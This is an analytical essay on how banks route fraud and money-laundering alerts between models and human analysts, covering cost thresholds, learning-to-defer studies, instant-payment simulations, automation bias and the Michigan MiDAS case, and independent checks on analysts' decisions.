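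The triage model in the earlier example closed 10,008 alerts, of which 18 (0.18%) were true cases. Reading all the closed alerts would cost about €300,000 and, at 60% recall, catch about eleven cases worth €216,000 in total. The bank is right to leave the group unread if a missed case costs €20,000, as assumed here, but wrong if it costs more than about €27,800. Even at €20,000, some closed alerts may be worth reading, because those just below the cut-off are more likely to be suspicious than the rest. The bank should therefore set the cut-off where the next alert has a 0.25% chance of being suspicious, rather than where the closed group averages 0.25%.

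The formula works only if p is a real probability, and a model's score often isn't one. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, trained a fraud classifier that gave extra weight to the rare fraudulent examples, a standard technique. Of the 103,165 test transactions it scored between 0.2 and 0.8, only 184, or 0.18%, were fraudulent. Reading a score of 0.2 as a 20% chance of fraud would have overstated the risk about a hundredfold. Before using the formula, a bank has to check how often alerts with a given score prove suspicious.

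Reviewers also escalate harmless alerts. Let f be the share of harmless alerts they wrongly escalate and F the cost of each such mistake. The threshold becomes

p > (r + fF)/(hM + fF).

If reviewers wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts, at a cost of €400 each in further investigation, the threshold rises from 0.25% to about 0.42%. If some of these escalations end in wrongful account closures and raise the average cost to €4,000, the threshold rises to almost 1.9%. It then depends much more on the harm to innocent customers than on the analyst's €30.

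Deng gives a broader version that includes automatic blocking. The benefits of automation are the review costs it saves and the value of the fraud it blocks that a reviewer would have let through. The losses are the value of the fraud it approves that a reviewer would have caught, and the cost of inconveniencing the legitimate customers it blocks.

Harm also varies from case to case, so a bank with limited time should rank alerts by probability multiplied by harm. In Deng's tests on European card payments, the fraudulent share of approved transactions was about three times as large by value as by number. In his blockchain data, the share by value was less than a twentieth of the share by number. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, which reports a simulation from medical billing, also supports weighting by harm. It compared ways of choosing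 which 20% of machine-coded records a person should check. Choosing by the money at stake cut a reimbursement-weighted measure of error by 43.2%. Choosing the records on which the model was least confident cut it by 19.7%, no better than choosing at random. Weighting errors by money favours the method that selects by money, but a bank that wants to reduce harm has the same reason to weight errors by harm.

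### The duty to report suspicion

A lawyer might object to the entire calculation, because the law requires a firm that suspects money laundering to report it, even if the suspicion costs more to investigate than it is worth. On this view, a bank that closes alerts with a 0.2% chance of being suspicious is accepting some breaches of the law to save money.

The counterargument from risk-based supervision is that a bank's duty to report begins when it suspects something, and the formula determines where it looks. No bank examines every transaction by hand. The Financial Action Task Force recommends that firms put more effort where the risk is higher and allows simpler measures where it is lower. Any alert threshold, including the old rule about cash deposits over €10,000, already leaves some suspicious activity unexamined.

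This is a good defence of closing low-probability alerts unread, but it has limits. Once an analyst suspects a customer, the bank must report it regardless of cost. Many legal systems also require a report when a firm has reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if no employee was actually suspicious. If a well-calibrated model gives an alert a 40% chance of being suspicious, the bank would struggle to argue that it lacked such grounds just because its analysts were busy.

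The choice of M is open to abuse too. Victims bear most of the harm from laundering, so a bank that counts only its own losses and likely fines will set M too low and close too many alerts automatically. A single figure of €20,000 is implausible for terrorist financing or human trafficking, where small payments can accompany serious crimes. A bank can use different values for different kinds of alert and exclude some kinds from automatic closure. As with the tolerance for missed cases, someone outside the operation needs to review these figures.

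### Whether the evidence supports automatic action

The routing formula assumes the bank knows p. In fraud control, the outcomes that would reveal p arrive late, through disputes and investigations, and the bank's own actions affect which outcomes it sees. Deng asks when a bank has enough recent evidence to let a model act alone.

In Deng's framework, people audit a random sample of transactions, including ones the system would otherwise handle automatically. The bank uses the results to calculate an upper bound on the error rate for each range of scores, then adds an allowance for how much the rate may have changed since the audits. It automates an action only if the total is below a threshold it set in advance, and sends everything else to an analyst. The allowance has to rest on an assumption, because Deng proves that audits of past cases cannot guarantee today's error rate unless the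 bank assumes some limit on how fast things change.

In one decision record from his tests on online payments, the bank had completed 6,643 audits of transactions scoring at or below 0.0373 and found 85 errors. The upper limit on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the permitted 2%, so the system could approve such transactions automatically. It approved 2,777 and left 490 to analysts. It could not block any because the evidence for blocking was too weak. Analysts also audited 308 of the automatic approvals, so they reviewed 798 of the 3,267 transactions in total.

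Audits take up the same analysts' time that automation is supposed to save. When outcomes arrived three days late, auditing 5% of the online payments left analysts reviewing 27.0% of all transactions, because the evidence supported less automation. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, and auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. Allowing for change in the error rate had an even larger effect. The system could automate 84.4% of decisions with no allowance, but only 5.4% when Deng assumed that the error rate might rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted limit.

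Deng simulated the audits using the known labels in public datasets, so they always gave the right answer, which human audits would not always do. The framework also doesn't specify how much change to allow for, and a bank that wants more automation has an incentive to assume that little will change.

### Learning which cases to hand to whom

Routing by score treats all reviewers alike. The oldest method, called learning with a reject option, sends a case to a person when the model is uncertain. But a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for the analyst, whose time might be more useful elsewhere. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate how likely the human is to be right. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe the original version, which trains one model to classify cases and, together with it, another to decide which cases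 to hand over. Training penalizes the system for the machine's errors on the cases it keeps, and for the human's errors plus a fixed penalty per case on those it hands over. The fixed penalty plays the same role as r in the routing formula.

Leitão and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, explain why this method is hard to use in fraud review. Training requires a human decision on every example, but fraud analysts may see only the most difficult 5% of purchases. The classifier can also become useless on the cases it would hand over, because training no longer penalises its mistakes there. If the analysts are away, it has to decide cases it never learned to handle. The method also considers one case at a time, so it would send everything to the best analyst on the team.

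Testing better ways to divide cases required a record of many analysts' decisions on the same cases, and no large public one existed for fraud. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated 50 analysts in *FiFAR*, using a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. To produce each decision, they took the correct answer and reversed it with a probability that depended on the application's features and usually on the fraud model's score. Some analysts relied heavily on that score, some used few features, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. Each could review a limited number of cases per batch, and in some tests half of the analysts were absent.

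The team compared three ways of distributing work in 300 scenarios. The simple method automatically rejected the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. The other two methods learned to predict each analyst's errors and assigned cases accordingly. With a mix of analyst types, the simple method did best. It reduced a weighted count of errors from 918 for the model alone to about 755, compared with between 765 and 790 for the learned methods. The learned methods may have had too few frauds in their training data to predict who would miss one. The more elaborate learned method did best when every analyst was of a simpler type, such as those who mostly followed the model's score.

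DeCCaF, the same group's next system, did better. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trained one model to estimate whether an application was fraudulent and another to estimate whether a particular analyst would judge it correctly. The second model needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is what a bank normally has. A solver then assigns cases a batch at a time, within each analyst's workload limit. It maximizes the overall chance of correct decisions, so the best analyst gets the cases that the others would handle worst.

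Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts and a classifier, and gave each of the ten about a tenth of the alerts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and beat the competing methods in five of six scenarios. In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 when the ten shared the alerts at random, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Random sharing achieved about half of the improvement. In the sixth scenario, where wrongly rejecting a customer cost very little, DeCCaF did no better than random sharing.

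These results come from simulated analysts. Every simulated decision starts from the right answer, and its errors follow a smooth mathematical function of the application's features, which a model can learn. Real analysts get tired, copy one another and change their habits after training. They can also phone the customer, which no simulated analyst does. *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* is a later paper by Alves, Leitão and colleagues on an extended version of FiFAR. It reports that the simulated analysts resemble real experts in their consistency and in how often they agree. It also finds that the ranking of assignment methods changes significantly with the analysts available. A bank would therefore have to test a method on its own staff rather than choose one from the published rankings. It would also have to keep testing, because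 learning to defer works less well when the data change, as *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* points out.

Targeted assignment also distorts measures of analysts' performance. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their measured accuracy will fall and a mediocre colleague's may rise. The DeCCaF paper suggests occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare their performance on a similar mix of cases.

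### Instant payments with too few reviewers

Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, handled about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. Once a transfer settles, the paying bank cannot reverse it, and criminals often move the money on within minutes. In 2025 the central bank's recovery procedure returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims.

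*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system with about a million accounts. Each transfer goes through, waits for an analyst, or is blocked automatically. A waiting transfer goes through if no analyst reaches it before the deadline. The team adjusted the simulator to match the central bank's 2025 figures, then compared several routing rules with six analysts and with three.

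| Routing rule | Fraud value lost, six analysts | Fraud value lost, three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Let everything pass | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Send high scores to analysts, up to an hourly cap | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| Send high scores to analysts and block the very highest | 12.1% | 32.0% |
| Send fewer alerts to analysts as the queue grows | 22.1% | 31.4% |

With six analysts, automatic blocking had a clear advantage because it stopped the most suspicious transfers without using anyone's time. With three, it did no better than the queue-aware rule. The fixed rule kept sending more alerts than the analysts could read, and 77% of them expired, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule. An early set of runs suggested that the queue-aware rule was better with four analysts, but ten new runs did not confirm this.

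When the six-analyst team's hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the alerts under the blocking rule expired. Scheduling the same number of hours to match when payments arrived cut this to 2%.

If an alert expires before an analyst reads it, the transfer is approved by default. The bank's procedure may describe these transfers as "subject to human review" even if three quarters of them go through unread. A bank that reports how many alerts it sent to analysts should therefore also report how many they read before the deadline.

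Human review didn't eliminate wrongful blocks either. Over 20 simulated days, six analysts and the automatic blocking rule together stopped 404 legitimate transfers. The analysts refused 361 of these, and the rule blocked the other 43. Because the simulated analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate transfers they see, they must have released nearly 12,000 others. The rule blocked so few only because its scores were good. When Zeimarani and colleagues made the scores very noisy, the rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate transfers and did far more harm than letting everything pass.

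The comparisons between rules are more trustworthy than the absolute losses. The researchers assumed values for the analysts' speed and accuracy. For example, they assumed that analysts stop 55% of transfers in which a fraudster has talked the victim into paying and 85% of transfers from a hijacked account. They also applied each rule to every bank in the country, so the figures include money saved when another bank stopped the criminals' onward transfers. The simulator also produced a recovery rate of 11.4%, below the 14.2% that the central bank recorded in early 2026.

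### An AI agent between the classifier and the reviewer

Sharma's July 2026 study tested a newer division of labour, in which an AI agent investigates uncertain cases and a rule decides which ones a person should see. The data came from PaySim, a simulated mobile-money service with 6.4 million transactions, of which 8,213 were fraudulent. Sharma took 60 cases that a classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. The agent ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B and could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and explain why.

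The agent was right in 39 cases, or 65.0%. Treating every classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud was right in 43, or 71.7%. The agent disagreed with the classifier eight times, correcting two errors and introducing six. In all eight, it rejected the classifier's finding of fraud because the transaction looked more like a legitimate past case than a fraudulent one. Its written explanations were coherent even when it was wrong, and it never chose to escalate.

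Sharma then devised an escalation rule. A case goes to a person if the agent flags it for escalation, or if the agent's answer differs from the classifier's and the classifier's score is either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. Otherwise, the agent's answer stands. The rule sent two of the 60 cases to a person, and the agent had been wrong about both. Of the 58 cases resolved automatically, the agent got 39 (67.2%) right.

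Sharma wrote the rule after seeing these same cases and calls the result exploratory. The result is also poor, because even if a human had corrected both escalated cases, the system would have been right on 41 of 60 cases, two fewer than the classifier alone. A stronger language model may well do better than Llama 3.3, which is old by late 2026 standards. Half the cases in the sample were fraudulent, so we can't infer from them how the system would perform on real traffic.

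Escalating only the cases on which the classifier and the agent disagree misses the errors they share, and a better agent would not remove this weakness. Both were wrong in 15 of the 60 cases, so sending all eight disagreements to a perfect reviewer would have raised the number of correct decisions only to 45. To catch the shared errors, people would have to review some cases on which the classifier and the agent agree.

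## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person corrects mistakes the machine would have made. Zeimarani and colleagues, like others who simulated routing, had to assume how often that happens.

The argument for human approval has four premises. The first three are that when the machine makes a mistake, the reviewer sees the evidence of it, recognises what that evidence means, and is willing to overrule the machine. The fourth is that reviewers are right when they overrule the machine.

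To correct a machine's mistake, a reviewer must see the decisive evidence, recognise its significance and overrule the recommendation. If reviewers succeed 80% of the time at each step they reach, they correct only 51% of the mistakes. They can also introduce new ones. Suppose a system recommends the wrong outcome in 5 of every 100 cases. If reviewers correct half of these errors but also overturn 3% of the 95 correct recommendations, they remove 2.5 errors and add 2.85. Review then helps only if the errors it removes are worse than those it adds.

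### Rare cases are easy to miss

People miss a rare target more often than a common one, even when both are equally easy to see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%. In other laboratory studies, untrained searchers sometimes missed 40% or more of the targets when these appeared in a tenth of trials or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. None of these people were financial analysts, but training does not remove the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and American airport screeners, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

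When targets are rare, people inspect fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and need more evidence before they report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They raise fewer false alarms but also detect fewer targets. A manager who sees faster work and fewer needless escalations could easily mistake this change for an improvement.

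In the earlier worked example, 4.3% of alerts were true, well within the range where laboratory searchers do badly. Analysts read files rather than scan images, so we cannot assume the fourfold figure applies to banks. Still, the decisive fact in an alert may be one line in a long statement, and an analyst who has found nothing in the last twenty files has some reason to stop reading early.

A reviewer who checks an AI's recommendations is looking for the AI's mistakes, which are rarer still. If the AI becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes may become harder to catch. In the example, staff who re-read the automatically closed alerts would find one true case in about 556. That rate is similar to those in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets well below 1%.

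### What fraud analysts did with scores and explanations

Banks often hope that explaining a model's score will help analysts recognise when the score is wrong. Jesus, Bento and colleagues at Feedzai tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). They gave three professional fraud analysts an online retailer's transactions that were hard for the model to classify, half of which were fraudulent.

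With only the transaction data, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took 59.5 seconds on average. When they also saw the model's score, they took 44.6 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. For some transactions, they also saw the six features that had affected the score most, as identified by one of three common explanation methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter). Their accuracy was then between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the gain over the score alone was small enough to be due to chance.

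The analysts caught only 36% of the frauds with the data alone and 25% with the score. They approved about three quarters of all transactions although half were fraudulent. A follow-up study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), suggests that they may have expected fraud to be as uncommon as in their ordinary work.

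The follow-up gave the same three analysts transactions they had not seen before. Of these, 15% were fraudulent, matching the retailer's actual rate among reviewed transactions. Analysts could now also escalate a case to a senior colleague. Two added conditions showed them sham explanations, one made of random features and the other of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp. Each condition had 500 transactions.

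| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
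| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

This time the score improved accuracy, because the analysts refused fewer legitimate purchases, but they caught no more fraud with it. Much of the time saved came from analysts being more confident and escalating fewer cases. The averages include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation, so the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Accuracy is again a poor measure, because approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues preferred to measure the revenue lost through wrong decisions, which the score did not significantly change.

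Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions, but they did raise confidence. Analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with a genuine explanation. The analysts noticed that the sham explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, but they did not escalate more cases.

Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real ten-point fall in the share caught. It gives no evidence that explanations help, and it cannot rule out that they do harm. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so the effect of new information cannot be separated from the effect of practice.

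*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) had more participants, 159 in all, but most were students and none worked on financial-crime data. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly predicted that someone earned over $50,000 a year. They were right 59% of the time before seeing a SHAP explanation and 61% afterwards. A statistical test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. In the second experiment, on school grades, explanations again did not improve accuracy, but they changed what participants noticed. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people who saw an explanation mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 who did not.

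Newer studies use language models and report better results, but they measure other things. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system in which a language model turns a money-mule score into a written explanation. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89%, and analysts found the text less tiring than charts of SHAP values. However, the 61% came from the old rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new detection model from that of the new explanations. If the analysts who read the explanations also decided which alerts were worthwhile, persuasive explanations could have raised the figure even if they were wrong.

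In a master's thesis, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) tested 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a Georgian bank. They did tasks such as reviewing a contract in Slovak and checking a company for bad press, some with a language model and some without. With the model, they took less than half as long on average and were significantly more accurate. This is good evidence that AI can help staff read foreign documents. But Bagashvili doesn't report planting errors in the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether staff would catch the model's mistakes.

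Explanations may help people catch some kinds of mistake but not others. In an experiment for the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, consumers looked for errors in automated credit decisions. A list of the data used made wrong inputs harder to spot but flawed reasoning easier to challenge, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer much easier than working it out. Showing an analyst two dates of birth side by side makes checking that easy, but listing the features that raised a laundering score usually doesn't.

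### Fatigue from false alarms

Long runs of false alerts can tire analysts and lead them to expect that the next alert will be false. That expectation is usually correct, and in the worked example an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time. Human-factors researchers call it disuse when people stop heeding a warning system because it has given too many false alarms.

Claims about analyst fatigue are common in writing on money laundering, but few studies measure it. Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, review the literature and link fatigue to the Australian bank Westpac's A$1.3 billion fine for more than 23 million breaches. They also attribute the breaches to poor internal oversight and late reporting, which analyst fatigue would not explain. Their article proposes a theory but does not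 test it on analysts.

The results of the Feedzai follow-up hint at fatigue, although the experiment was not designed to study it. The three analysts reviewed 3,500 transactions. They approved 72% in the opening stage, 81% once they had the score, and almost 86% in the sham conditions at the end, while the share of frauds they caught fell from 49% to between 30% and 39%. They may have grown tired, learned that most transactions were legitimate, or responded to changes on the screen. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but a bank should try to, because rest may relieve tiredness but will not change how rarely analysts see fraud. The bank could start by comparing each analyst's results on similar cases early and late in a shift.

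### Willingness to overrule

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation, or the absence of a warning, over the available evidence. It can lead an analyst to close an alert on the AI's advice even though the customer's invoices are missing. It can also cause errors of omission, such as ignoring a strange payment because no system flagged it.

A person who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not prove bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter measure, the number of cases in which someone changed a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice.

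*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of the AI label alone. More than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some were told that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers corrected lenient grades about equally often in both groups, but corrected harsh grades less often when they believed an AI had given them. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most. If fraud analysts behave similarly, they may be quicker to accept an accusation against an innocent customer when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague.

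The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were labelling data. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers defer to AI less, and some of it comes from people more like bank analysts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by hurrying and had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing work like their own found much weaker bias or none. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) observed working analysts and found that they often checked the AI's suggestions with their traditional methods. Professional analysts may therefore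 be less deferential than the best-known experiments suggest. But people in a study know they are being watched and rarely have a backlog of several hundred alerts.

### Whether reviewers overrule the right recommendations

A reviewer who often rejects the machine's advice may be overruling it when it is right. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair.

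Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but bias by nationality remained.

The participants often overruled the AI, but no more often when its advice was discriminatory. They used their own preferences, which were sometimes biased as well. The result is often described as people deferring to machines, which does not quite fit the figures. An early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the participants had largely ignored the AI's advice. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time.

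In interviews, participants in the experiment put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the European Commission concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. A bank leaves its analysts without that guidance if it asks them to "challenge the model" but doesn't define a good reason for doing so. The experiment tested lending and hiring, not alert review, but its participants included bank staff making decisions about bank customers.

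The Parliament Magazine mentions child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, but it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Child-welfare workers know things about a family that are not in the data. Fraud analysts have a similar advantage if they can call the customer, but not if they see only the model's inputs.

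### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison between decisions a computer made alone and decisions a person had handled. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for mismatches between what employers had paid and what claimants had reported. MiDAS used fixed rules, not machine learning.

*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes the rules. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, and anyone who did not reply within 10 or 14 days was found by default to have committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of several times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages.

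The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

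The widely quoted 93% error rate, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier check of only some of the cases.

Findings that a person had handled were wrong about half as often as those no person had handled. Human review may explain some of the difference, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and those it sent to investigators may have been stronger to begin with. Even so, 44% of the findings that investigators handled were wrong, almost 10,000 false findings of fraud in all.

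The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on spreading a person's wages evenly over a quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have worked while claiming. The federal labour department later disallowed the practice. Another 15% of reversals followed information from the claimant that the original reviewer did not have.

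The court found that staff who decided cases applied the same decision rules as the computer system, MiDAS. Because the error was in the rules, an investigator could follow them carefully and still reach the same wrong answer. Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. MiDAS could not judge intent, and under the same rules, staff were to infer it when people did not respond.

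The agency's consultants had recommended a system in which the computer proposed an outcome and an examiner reviewed it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the computer. The consultants also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Both proposals would have made it easier for examiners to agree with the computer than to disagree.

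Michigan stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and later banned fraud findings based solely on a mismatch found by computer. In 2022 the state settled a class action whose plaintiffs had accused the agency of wrongly seizing paychecks, tax refunds and other assets (State of Michigan, 2022). The MiDAS staff were benefit examiners, but a bank can create the same problem by giving analysts a checklist built from the same rules or features as the model, because reviewers can catch only the errors that their permitted grounds for a decision allow them to consider.

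### Changing the reviewer's task and screen

Having analysts record a decision before they see the model's score or recommendation is the best supported of several changes that might help them catch errors. This reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. It also lets the bank compare analysts' first and final decisions to measure both the benefit and the harm of showing the score. For example, the score might lead analysts to correct 40 wrong first answers in 1,000 and to abandon 15 right ones.

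In the first Feedzai experiment, analysts without the score took 15 seconds longer per case. At that rate, the 20,880 alerts in the worked example would take about 86 extra hours, a small addition to the 10,000 hours needed to review each one for half an hour. Laundering cases are longer, though, so the delay might be too. Even with the score hidden, analysts know that some system raised the alert, which is itself a recommendation. An analyst who has committed to an answer may also be slow to change it when the model is right.

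Mixing known suspicious cases into the queue makes such cases less rare for reviewers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was giving searchers short bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but false alarms also rose. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. A few planted cases may not be enough. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did no better than having two readers screen each image.

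The more common a bank wants true cases to be, the more known cases it has to add. Raising their share of 1,000 alerts from 4.3% to 10% would take about 63 added cases, and reaching 50% would take more than 900. Short practice sessions are therefore more realistic than adding cases to the whole queue, but they need convincing cases with reliable answers, and the extra false alarms harm customers. Separately, a bank can use planted cases to measure how much reviewers miss. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for finding rare targets improved detection, although rarity still had the stronger effect. A bank that offered such rewards would have to avoid paying analysts to accuse people.

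The evidence for capping caseloads is weaker than the popularity of caps suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and slower work did not eliminate the rare-target effect. But a cap could be worthwhile even if it improved detection only slightly. If it raises the cost of a review from €30 to €40, 4.3% of alerts are true, and each missed case does €20,000 of harm, the extra €10 pays for itself once recall rises by about 1.2 percentage points. This assumes that the bank hires enough analysts to review all the alerts. Otherwise, the cap leaves some of them unread in a backlog.

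Warning reviewers about AI errors takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. But people can notice an error and still not correct it, as the analysts with sham explanations showed.

Many review screens let an analyst accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason for rejecting it. The data-labelling experiment suggests that this extra work will discourage corrections. Requiring a reason for agreement as well would make the effort more equal, though the experiment did not test this remedy. At 30 seconds per alert, this would add 174 hours of work over the 20,880 alerts. A useful reason names a fact from the case, such as an invoice that matches the payment. If the bank accepts "no suspicious activity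 identified" as a reason, analysts will soon paste it into every file, and the requirement will take up their time without making them examine cases more carefully.

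## Independent checks on analysts' decisions

An analyst who overlooks a payment will not mention it in the file, so the file alone rarely reveals the mistake. Someone else has to examine the case, and the value of that review depends on how independent it is.

Independence can mean that the checker has a separate reporting line, so neither the analyst nor the analyst's manager controls the checker's pay, promotion or findings. It can mean that the check is blind, so the checker doesn't know what the analyst or the model decided. It can also mean that the checker uses different evidence or methods, such as returning to the original transactions or questioning the customer instead of rereading the analyst's file.

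A separate reporting line reduces the pressure to approve a colleague's work, a blind check prevents the reviewer from copying the first analyst's decision, and different evidence can reveal what the first file left out. A check can have one of these qualities without the others. An outside auditor who reads a closed case with the analyst's conclusion at the top has a separate reporting line but is not blind. Two colleagues who judge the same alert without conferring are blind to each other's decisions, but they share a manager and probably see the same data.

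### Four kinds of check

Quality control happens before a decision takes effect, as when a team leader returns a proposed closure because the invoices are missing. Re-review, which the industry often calls quality assurance, is a second examination of an alert that someone else has already decided. Mondaq's *Quality Control Unveiled Insights From Transaction Monitoring* compares quality control to a car's windscreen and quality assurance to its rear-view mirror. Independent testing examines the whole programme, including quality control and re-reviews. Audit is one function that can carry out this testing, and American regulators use "audit" and "independent testing" almost interchangeably.

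| Check | Separate reporting line | Blind to the first decision | Different evidence or methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Usually not | Usually not | Rarely |
| Re-review | Sometimes | Only if the bank designs it so | Only if the bank designs it so |
| Independent testing, by auditors or others | Yes | Not necessarily | Usually, since it covers systems and policies too |

According to FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, the people who test a bank's compliance program should report directly to the board or to a committee made up mainly of outside directors. A consultant who trained the bank's staff or wrote its policies should not also test them. A small bank may use its own employees if they have no part in the function they test. The manual sets no fixed frequency for testing but gives every 12 to 18 months as an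 example. Examiners review board minutes and similar documents to check whether the testers reported to the board.

The manual is much less specific about analysts' decisions. It suggests that testers may evaluate the SARs a bank has filed or prepared, but it does not mention sampling closed alerts. A tester could follow that suggestion and examine only the cases in which analysts found something suspicious.

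A pending reform may further limit testers' discretion. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) describes a proposed rule under which testers must be independent of the anti-money-laundering function and use objective criteria. They should not substitute their subjective judgement for the bank's. The rules were still proposals in October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

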